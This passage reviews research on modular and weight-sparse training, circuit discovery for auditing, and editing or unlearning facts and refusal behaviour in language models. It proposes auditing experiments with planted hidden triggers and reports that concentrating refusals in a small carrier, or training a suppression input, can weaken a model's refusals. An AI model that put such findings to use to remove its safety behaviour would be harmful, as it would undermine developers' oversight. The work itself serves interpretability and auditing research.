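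The study also tested whether clusters form when a task has separate parts. Some networks were trained to add the labels of two unrelated images, which they could do by processing each image separately and combining the results at the end. Relative to shuffled copies of themselves, these networks were more clusterable than networks given two images of the same class. Their raw n-cut scores were also somewhat lower in convolutional networks, but not in multi-layer perceptrons, so this is only modest evidence that clusters reflect separate parts of a task.

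In *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) found that the clusters in ordinary trained models were heavily entangled, so they added a term to the training loss that favors connections within clusters. Their clusterability score reaches 1 when no connections cross between clusters.

To measure the benefit of modular training, the researchers pruned a CIFAR-10 classifier separately for each class and counted the parameters left in each circuit. The ordinary network's circuits had 61.25% more parameters on average, so the modular network's circuits were more than a third smaller. On handwritten digits, they were about a quarter smaller. Even without modular training, the CIFAR-10 circuits made up about 1% of the network or less, so most of the reduction in how much someone has to inspect came from pruning.

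The evidence that the clusters specialised is mixed. On handwritten digits, single clusters learned nearly complete circuits for some classes. Golechha and colleagues also divided part of a language model into four clusters and ran it with one cluster switched on at a time. They report that about 30% of samples relied on all four clusters in the ordinary model, compared with about 1% in the modular one. But according to their description, they counted how many clusters failed on each sample when used alone. A low count would then mean that several clusters could each handle the same sample, which is closer to duplication than specialisation.

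In small transformers trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock), the model divided into clusters seemed to learn the same algorithm as an ordinary one. The clusters left fewer places to search for a circuit, but someone would still have to work out the algorithm.

### Keeping connections short

In an ordinary network, swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the output or the usual training penalties, so nothing encourages related neurons to be near each other. Liu and colleagues designed brain-inspired modular training (BIMT) to change this. They give each neuron a position in space, penalise longer connections more heavily, and periodically swap neurons if this shortens the connections. They hope this will make groups of neurons with the same function visible in a diagram of the network.

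*Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, 2024) tested whether BIMT also helps an automated search. Nainani trained small digit classifiers in five ways and looked for the neurons that detect circles. The search copied activations from a run on an 8 into a run on a 3, one neuron at a time, and kept the neurons that brought the output closest to that for the 8. The table compares BIMT with ordinary training and with L1 regularisation, a standard penalty on weight size that does not depend on the distance between neurons.

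| Training | Difference between the circuit's logits and the network's | Share of the network in the circuit | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.94 | 13.7% | 95.4 seconds |
| L1 only | 2.34 | 4.5% | 94.3 seconds |
| BIMT | 1.27 | 1.4% | 93.8 seconds |

BIMT produced the smallest circuit, but plain L1 regularisation gave most of the improvement over ordinary training. In a second test, for neurons that detect straight lines, the logit differences for BIMT and L1 were too close to tell apart. These differences may also favour both methods unfairly, because penalising large weights tends to make all the logits smaller.

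Nainani concludes that BIMT makes circuit discovery significantly more efficient, but the search was less than 3% faster than in the ordinary network. Swapping neurons also increased training memory by about half. These results support a claim about circuit size in digit classifiers, but not about how well people understand the circuits.

In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) applied a similar penalty to agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The agents moved around small grids, either to reach a goal while avoiding moving obstacles or to find the right key. Each agent's network had two hidden layers of 32 neurons. An algorithm then grouped the neurons by the strength of their connections and how closely their activations rose and fell together.

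The modules matched directions of movement. Soligo and colleagues disabled a module by setting all its parameters to −50. Disabling one module reduced forward and backward moves by 83% in a three-dimensional grid, and disabling one in another task reduced up and down moves by 95%. The agents in the obstacle tasks succeeded less often with a module disabled, but the share of their actions that ended in failure did not rise, which suggests that the other modules still produced sensible actions. The separation was less even in a less strongly penalised network, where disabling one module reduced moves along its axis by 91% and disabling the other reduced them by only 42%.

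These modules are easier to understand than a list of neurons because a person can state what each one does. But at the point where modules appeared, the average reward had fallen by 11.4% and 12.5% in the two obstacle tasks and by 0.8% in the key task. The networks also had 89% to 96.5% fewer parameters than ordinary ones, so an auditor would have had much less to read even without the modules.

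In the same study, inspection exposed a flaw. Soligo and colleagues trained an agent to play Pong and saw in the network diagram that it relied heavily on the opponent's position. The opponent always followed the ball, so its position was a useful clue, but the agent would have struggled against an opponent that played differently. They removed that input and retrained the agent, with only a small loss in performance. This is useful evidence for sparse networks, but the Pong network had only one module, so modularity can't explain the discovery. Another team had also already reported the flaw.

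### Transformers with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI looked for small circuits in language models without dividing the models into clusters. They trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many neurons.

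"Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" tested sparse and dense models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a piece of text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, it searched for the smallest circuit that reached a chosen accuracy when everything outside the circuit was replaced with its average activation. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model that predicted code equally well. Deleting a circuit from the full model severely damaged performance on that circuit's task.

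The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another records which type it is. An attention head then carries this information to the end of the text. The circuit's four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the model, so an auditor who wanted to know everything they do would have to examine more than the nine connections used for this task.

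A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the tokens so far. One opening bracket among ten tokens gives an average of 0.1, and two give 0.2, so a high average suggests a list inside another list. But two opening brackets among 40 tokens give only 0.05. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would treat long nested lists as simple ones, and it did. They also correctly predicted that an unmatched bracket in a comment before the list would cause errors. Both predictions were about the full model, and the long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability.

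This is good evidence that reading a circuit can help people predict failures, which matters more to an auditor than circuit size. But the researchers chose three tasks that looked simple to interpret by hand, and each took about a day of work. They didn't test whether someone studying a dense model, or just trying unusual inputs, would have found the same failures.

Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues don't expect them to match the best models' abilities. Larger models improved the tradeoff between ability and circuit size, but the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. As an alternative, they trained sparse models to imitate dense ones and used the sparse models to change the dense models' answers on two simple tasks.

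Special training may not always be necessary to get small circuits. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that circuits made of MLP neurons are as sparse as those made of features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to describe activations using only a few features at a time. This gives less reason to replace neurons with learned features, but the result does not compare ordinary models with weight-sparse ones.

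### When a small circuit misleads

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the work on a smaller scale with two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of the three tasks, but their advantage was less consistent on the third. Drori then asked whether the circuits showed how the models worked.

One test used a nonsensical task that the model had no reason to learn. The circuit had to complete sentences such as "when rita went to the woods" with "when" if the name was female and "is" if it was male. Pruning still found a circuit that did this with more than 95% accuracy. It had about 30 nodes, compared with about ten for the circuit that chose the correct pronoun. Pruning can therefore assemble a circuit for a task that the full model doesn't perform.

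Another test shows how such a circuit could mislead an auditor. Given "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", the model should choose "him", referring to Leo. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences in which one name was male and the other female. On these sentences, a circuit can find the right pronoun either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. The two rules disagree when both names have the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of same-gender sentences, so it could not have relied on the second rule. But many of the 77 searches that reached the required accuracy found a circuit that used only the second rule. An auditor who read one of these circuits would expect the model to fail on same-gender sentences, which it usually gets right.

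Drori also found that setting deleted nodes to zero usually gave smaller circuits than setting them to their average value, as Gao and colleagues had done. Drori later suggested that the larger circuits might have been more faithful, even though they needed about 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing a pronoun. A smaller circuit is therefore an improvement only if it predicts the full model's behavior at least as well. Drori's results are evidence against the pruning method, but not against sparse training.

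In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) deleted one MLP weight at a time, without choosing a task in advance, and recorded where this changed the model's predictions. A language model then wrote a short rule for when each weight matters, and they tested the rule on new text.

Suppose deleting a weight raises the prediction error by 0.10. Restoring it only where the rule applies reduces the increase to 0.02, so the text where the rule applies accounts for 80% of the effect. Restoring it only where the rule doesn't apply reduces the increase to 0.09, so the remaining text accounts for 10%. The rule's score is the smaller of 80% and 90% (100% − 10%), which is 80%. A rule passes if it scores at least 75% and applies to no more than half the text. Without the limit on how much text it covers, a rule that the weight always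 matters would pass.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested rules that predict when a single weight matters. In two sparse models, 15.0% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights had rules that held up reliably over ten new samples of text, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. The fairest comparison is 9.6% with 1.5%, because those two models had the same architecture and training data. This suggests that sparse training makes single weights easier to describe, as well as shortening circuits. But most nonzero weights still failed the test, and predicting when a weight matters doesn't explain what it does. The test also suits sparse models better, since a dense model may have understandable parts that each span many weights.

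### Proofs about separate modules

An auditor might also want a proof that a network behaves correctly. Formal verification can show, for example, that a classifier gives the same answer for every image within a small distance of a given photograph. The computation required grows quickly with the number of neurons, because each ReLU neuron can be on or off. Twenty neurons have up to 1,048,576 combinations, while two independent modules of ten neurons have up to 1,024 each.

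Lee and colleagues claim that decomposing a network makes verification significantly more scalable, but they report no verification times and leave verification to future work. Soligo and colleagues also suggest verifying independent modules separately, but they don't try it.

Even if verifying a module is faster, the proof may not apply to the original network. The modules that passed Lee and colleagues' test still disagreed with BERT-small on some inputs. A proof about the modules would guarantee nothing about the original on those inputs, unless someone also proved a limit on how far the two can differ. The proof would be useful on its own only if the modules replaced the original network.

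A classifier's answer also depends on how the logits of all its modules compare. Suppose the toy classifier's detectors take values from 0 to 1, with whiskers at 1, the snout at 0.75, and fur anywhere from 0.5 to 1. The cat logit then ranges from 3 to 4 and the dog logit from 2.5 to 3.5. Both rise with fur, so the cat logit is always 0.5 higher. But someone who verified the modules separately would know only the two ranges, which overlap and so cannot prove that the answer is always "cat". When modules share detectors, separate proofs about each module may therefore not be enough to prove a claim about the whole classifier.

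### Would auditors find more faults?

None of these studies compared auditors given a modular network with auditors given an ordinary one to see which group found more faults. Gao and colleagues predicted real failures, and Soligo and colleagues spotted a real flaw, but neither study had a comparison group. Wang and colleagues, who extracted subnetworks for ImageNet classes, scored their saliency maps by how well the maps located objects, not by whether they helped people find mistakes. The evidence that modular networks are easier to audit therefore consists mainly of circuit size and a few successful examples.

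An experiment could test directly whether modular networks are easier to inspect. Researchers would train pairs of networks, one modular and one ordinary, that perform equally well, then plant the same fault in both members of some pairs. The fault might be a hidden trigger that changes the answer, or a reliance on the background of a photograph. Some faults should lie within one module and others should arise only when several modules interact, because dividing a network might make faults that depend on interactions harder to see. Other pairs should have no planted fault, so that the researchers can count false alarms.

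Researchers would then randomly assign auditors to the networks, with the same time and tools. One group should see only inputs and outputs, to test whether looking inside helps. Another should receive the modular network with its neurons divided into random groups of the same sizes as the real modules. If these auditors did as well as those given the real modules, the benefit would come from sparse connections or from having any division at all.

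The main measures would be the share of faults found, the number of false alarms and the time taken. Auditors should also predict the network's answers on new inputs, including inputs for which competing explanations imply different answers, such as Drori's sentences with two names of the same gender. The researchers could run the same test with automated auditors, which would allow many more trials.

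If auditors found 50% of the faults in ordinary networks and 70% in modular ones, researchers would need about 93 independent audits of each type to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They should also report the cost of training each network. If modular training costs 100 times as much, a developer might find more faults by training an ordinary network and spending the savings on more auditors.

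## Does knowing where a behaviour sits make it easier to edit?

Most people who want to change a model have one that wasn't trained to be modular. They usually try to find the part responsible for a behaviour and change only that part. This assumes that a behaviour is best edited where the network produces it. The toy classifier already gave a reason to doubt this, since adding 1 to its cat logit corrected its mistake about hairless cats without changing any detectors.

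### Tracing a fact and rewriting it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether knowing where a language model stores a fact makes that fact easier to edit. ROME, a popular editing method at the time, rewrote a fact by making a rank-one change to one MLP matrix. Its inventors had used causal tracing to help choose which layer to change.

Causal tracing starts with a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", for which the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the name lowers the probability to 0.001. The researcher then repeats the noisy run, but copies the activations of a few neighbouring layers from the clean run. The tracing effect of those layers is the share of the lost probability that returns:

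tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noisy)/(p_clean − p_noisy)

If copying the activations raised the probability of "Seattle" to 0.5, the effect would be 0.499/0.922, or 0.54.

Hase and colleagues took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly, and used ROME to replace each one with a falsehood. They scored each edit by how far it raised the probability of the false answer, as a share of the largest possible increase. If location mattered, edits should have worked best in layers with a large tracing effect. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's usual choice, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

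ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so these figures are weaker evidence than they seem. When almost every edit succeeds, tracing has little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other tasks, including erasing a fact. Across these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

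Many layers may be able to store a given fact, and an edit in one layer may override what the others contribute. This is plausible because each block of a transformer adds its output to a running total. Causal tracing may therefore correctly locate where the model carries a fact and still be a poor guide to where to edit it.

### Looking a fact up and reading it out

In *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), Guo, Syed and colleagues argue that localisation can help if it finds the right mechanism. When a model completes "Fact: [athlete] plays the sport of", MLPs in some layers first add information about the sport to the representation of the athlete's name. Other components then move this information to the end of the prompt and turn it into an answer. Methods such as causal tracing score components by their effect on the answer, so Guo and colleagues expected them to score these later components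 more highly. Changing those components would leave the information about the sport in the model, which could still use it to answer a differently worded question.

To find the lookup stage, the researchers trained simple classifiers to predict the sport from the activations after each layer, and chose the MLPs in the layers where accuracy rose fastest. They fine-tuned only those MLPs to give 16 or 64 athletes a wrong sport, while penalising changes to other facts and to ordinary text. For comparison, they applied the same fine-tuning to components chosen by tracing, to random components and to the whole model. The lookup, tracing and random sets had the same number of parameters.

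All the tests used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the question became multiple-choice, models with edited lookup MLPs gave the new answer more than 40% more often than models edited anywhere else. Guo and colleagues also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. About 20% of the forgotten facts returned after lookup edits, compared with up to 63% after edits guided by causal tracing. After the tracing-guided edits, classifiers could still identify the original sport almost perfectly from the models' early layers.

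The advantage did not appear in every task. When the researchers edited the model to say that every player of one sport played golf, most ways of choosing components worked about equally well. The retraining test also could not distinguish the methods on a second set of facts, because none of the edited models relearned them.

These results are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues. Guo and colleagues confirm that causal tracing is a poor guide to where to edit, since edits based on it often did no better than fine-tuning the whole model. They also chose one set of layers for a whole collection of facts, whereas Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing a fact revealed the best layer for editing it. So there is evidence that some stages of the computation are better places to edit than others, but not that each fact is stored in its own place.

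### Setting rows to zero

In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) edited a behaviour instead of a fact. They tried to make chat models refuse harmful requests more often by removing individual rows of weight matrices, each of which produces one of its matrix's outputs. To score each row, they estimated how strongly it pushed the model towards complying with harmful requests, subtracted the same estimate for similar harmless requests, and lowered the score if the row mattered for ordinary text. They then set the highest-scoring rows to zero, with no further training.

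The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In each layer, the control zeroed the same number of rows but chose them at random, which separates the effect of picking the right rows from the effect of picking the right layers.

| Harmful requests about | Rows set to zero | Refused after the edit | Refused after random rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| hate | 2% | 81% | 27% |
| crime | 2% | 93% | 26% |
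| adult content | 1% | 50% | 4% |
| medicine | 10% | 77% | 0.3% |
| law | 10% | 56% | 0.5% |

The unedited model refused 49% of the hateful requests, so zeroing random rows made it refuse fewer. The researchers tried 36 settings for the edit and used the best one for the random rows too, which favoured the edit, but the gaps are too large for this to explain them. A simpler rule, choosing the rows with the largest average activations, also failed, lowering refusal of hateful requests to 12%.

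The edits had considerable side effects. After the hate and crime edits, the model refused at most 8% of the matched harmless requests, but on a harder set of harmless requests that look harmful, refusals rose from 30% to between 57% and 88%. These edits also lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems by 22 to 34 percentage points. The medical and legal edits, which needed far more rows, reduced mathematics accuracy to about zero and lowered scores on a broad exam by about 45 points. The chosen rows matter to refusal, but many of them also affect other abilities.

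The set of rows was also not unique. Eswar and colleagues used two methods to estimate a row's influence. Both produced refusals, although their top 1% of rows overlapped by only 3% to 6%, compared with about 0.5% expected by chance. They conclude that many different sets are sufficient, and don't claim that any one of them is the mechanism.

### Packing a new behaviour into one part

Lin, He and colleagues (2026), in *Crafting Reversible SFT Behaviors in Large Language Models*, avoided the search by deciding where a behaviour would go. They began with an ordinary model and fine-tuned it to do something new. They then compressed the change in its weights:

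W = W_base + M ⊙ ΔW

The fine-tuned weights are W_base + M ⊙ ΔW, where W_base holds the original weights, ΔW is the change made by fine-tuning, and M is a mask that keeps some of that change and cancels the rest (⊙ multiplies matching entries). The researchers trained M and ΔW together to switch off as much of the mask as possible while keeping the loss on the new behaviour below a limit. They call the part of the change that remains a carrier. Every weight outside the carrier has its original value, so the new behaviour can't have a backup elsewhere in the fine-tuned weights. Their method is therefore closer to planning for removal before training than to finding a module afterwards.

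They tested three behaviours in four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The carriers were sparser than the full change but hardly tiny, since 38% to 84% of the mask's switches were off for the first two behaviours and 30% to 55% for the third:

- **Always answering "I don't know".** The carrier preserved this in at least 97.5% of cases.
- **Refusing harmful requests.** Refusal rates stayed between 88.5% and 98%.
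- **Writing like Shakespeare.** The carrier kept only a third to two-thirds of the style score.

To suppress a behaviour without changing any weights, Lin and colleagues trained an input that pushed the model back towards its original answers. The fixed answer almost disappeared, and the style scores returned to about their original level. Refusals fell less consistently. One model returned to its original rate, but another still refused 69% of harmful requests, compared with 25.5% before fine-tuning. Suppressing refusals lowered scores on a general knowledge exam by at most 5.6 points, while suppressing the Shakespearean style lowered them by 18 points in one model and 13 in another.

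The most useful comparison applied the same kind of suppression to models with ordinary fine-tuning. The table gives the KL divergence from the original model after suppression, where lower means closer.

| Behaviour and model | Carrier, suppression aimed at it | Carrier, suppression aimed only at outputs | Ordinary fine-tuning, aimed only at outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, DeepSeek 8B | 0.305 | 0.322 | 0.507 |
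| Refusal, Vicuna 7B | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.293 |
| Refusal, Qwen 0.6B | 0.196 | 0.182 | 0.330 |
| Refusal, Mistral 7B | 1.282 | 1.247 | 1.304 |
| Fixed answer, DeepSeek 8B | 1.039 | 0.794 | 2.452 |
| Shakespeare, DeepSeek 8B | 0.531 | 0.604 | 1.094 |

Models with carriers always ended up closer to the original. But fine-tuning only the carrier worked better than ignoring its location in just two of the six cases, and worse in three. Compressing the behaviour made it easier to reverse, but knowing its location made little difference. A further control would fine-tune only a random part of the same size, to test whether the choice of part matters.

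Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the same property creates a risk. If a developer concentrates a model's refusals in a small part of the network, someone else may find them easier to weaken.

### Removing a class from an image classifier

Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, edited the last layer of image classifiers. The main one was a ResNet-18 that sorts photographs into ten classes. Flovik trained a sparse autoencoder on the 512 activations that feed the last layer, and found that each class had one feature that was far more active than the others. To suppress a feature, the method multiplies each weight leaving activation j by

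max(0, 1 − α|c_j|)

where c_j is the strength of the feature's link to that activation and α sets the strength of the edit. With α = 2, an activation with a link of 0.5 loses all its influence, while one with a link of 0.1 keeps 80%.

Suppressing the "church" feature reduced accuracy on churches to nearly zero and left the other nine classes relatively unaffected. The formula weakens the same activations for every class, so this result shows that the other classes don't depend much on those activations. The result held when Flovik trained the autoencoder ten times from different starting points. Side effects were larger on CIFAR-100, where classes shared more features.

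A second feature responded to towers, which appear in photographs of churches and of some old petrol pumps. Suppressing the feature lowered accuracy on petrol pumps, hardly changed it on churches, and slightly improved it on chain saws. So an editor could not have predicted from the feature's name which class would lose accuracy.

Flovik compared the method with a ROME-style edit based on a single photograph and with a temporary change to the activations. Both removed the class about as well as the method did, with little damage to the other classes. For this task, subtracting a large number from the church logit should also work and is even simpler. It requires no knowledge of features and would leave the scores of the other nine classes unchanged. All these edits leave the detectors in the earlier layers intact, as does deleting the toy classifier's output weights for cats.

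### Changing emoticons by hand

Bushnaq and colleagues tried to edit their 67-million-parameter model, using their parameter decomposition, VPD, so that it would complete every emoticon as a surprised face, such as ":o". The model could not just learn to write "o" after every colon, because most colons are not part of emoticons.

VPD found six pieces in one MLP matrix that respond mainly to the first character of an emoticon. The researchers replaced one piece's output list U with a direction that raises the logit of "o". They kept its input list V, so the piece still responded to the same inputs. They could then vary the strength of the edit.

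The edit made "o" more likely in the intended places, but it also altered other predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues measured these changes in the 20 tokens on either side of an emoticon and in text across the whole dataset. For comparison, they trained low-rank adapters to make the same change while altering predictions in the surrounding text as little as possible. An adapter trained on ten examples altered other predictions less than the hand edit did near emoticons, but more across the dataset. An adapter trained on 947 examples altered them less in both places.

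Hand editing may therefore be worthwhile when examples are scarce, but ordinary training did better once there were enough of them. The comparison is weak evidence on whether knowing a behaviour's location makes it easier to edit, because the adapters changed the same matrix and trained on passages that VPD had picked out. Applying the same edit to other pieces would show how much the choice of piece mattered.

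### Pruned abilities can return

A model can relearn a behaviour even after neurons tied to it are deleted. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, tested this in small language models they had trained to label names in text. They ranked the neurons by how differently they responded to place names and to other words, then deleted the top half. In DistilBERT, a model with 66 million parameters, the F1 score (which combines missed names and false alarms, with 1 as a perfect score) fell from 0.937 to 0.034. After two more passes through the training data, it was back to 0.915.

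The neurons that took over were often in earlier layers, and many had originally responded to related words. They also kept some of their old functions. The deletion had therefore removed the parts the model was using for the task, but not its ability to do the task in other ways.

Two details limit what this shows about localisation. Deleting half of a model's neurons is an imprecise edit, and in another model, DistilGPT2, deleting a random half did more damage than deleting the neurons for place names. Lo and colleagues also retrained the models on the original task, which supplied the information that the deletion was supposed to remove. A fast recovery could mean that much of the ability had survived, or that the task is quick to learn.

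The test Guo and colleagues used avoids the second problem. If a model retrained on half of the forgotten athletes can also name the sports of the other half, that information must have come mostly from what remained in its weights. Their result of about 20% is better than 63%, but some facts still survived the most durable edit they found.

### Separating the location from the editing method

An edit can succeed because someone chose the right part of the model or because the editing method works almost anywhere, as ROME seems to. To find out which, researchers need to keep the method fixed and change only the location. Guo and colleagues did this for fine-tuning, and Eswar and colleagues did it for zeroing rows. Neither team could check whether it had found the true location, because nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact.

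In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) built models in which they knew where personal details were stored. They divided the profiles of 1,200 fictional people from an existing dataset into six groups, and trained the models so that each group's personal details updated only its own random 5% of the eligible weights. The aim was then to make the models forget three groups and keep the other three. Existing unlearning methods stopped the models from giving the details, but were highly imprecise about which weights they changed, and the details could resurface. When given the true location, even a simple gradient-based method erased the details thoroughly and made them hard to recover.

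This is the best evidence that correct localisation can help by itself. But the researchers had stored the details to be forgotten and the details to be kept in separate weights, and an ordinary model may have no such separation. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) suggests that the separation matters. It varied only the model, keeping the data and the three unlearning algorithms the same. With each algorithm, models whose representations were less entangled lost less of what they were supposed to keep.

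A fuller test on ordinary models would apply one editing method to four locations:

- the part located for the target behaviour
- a random part with the same number of weights in each layer
- the part located for a different behaviour of the same kind
- the whole model

The researchers would tune the method equally carefully for each location and adjust its strength until all four edits had the same effect on the target. They would then compare the side effects, the answers to reworded questions, and how much of the original behaviour returned after retraining on related examples. They would repeat the experiment with a second editing method to test whether the best location depends on the method.

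Most studies lack the third location. If a fact about one athlete is just as easy to edit in the part located for another athlete, finding the right kind of part is enough, and researchers don't need to trace each fact separately. Eswar and colleagues could run a similar test with the rows they have already found. In one of their models, the rows for hate and crime overlap by 0.445, but neither set overlaps by more than 0.13 with the rows for medicine or law. If the particular rows matter, zeroing the crime rows should make the model refuse hateful requests far more often than zeroing an equal number of law rows.
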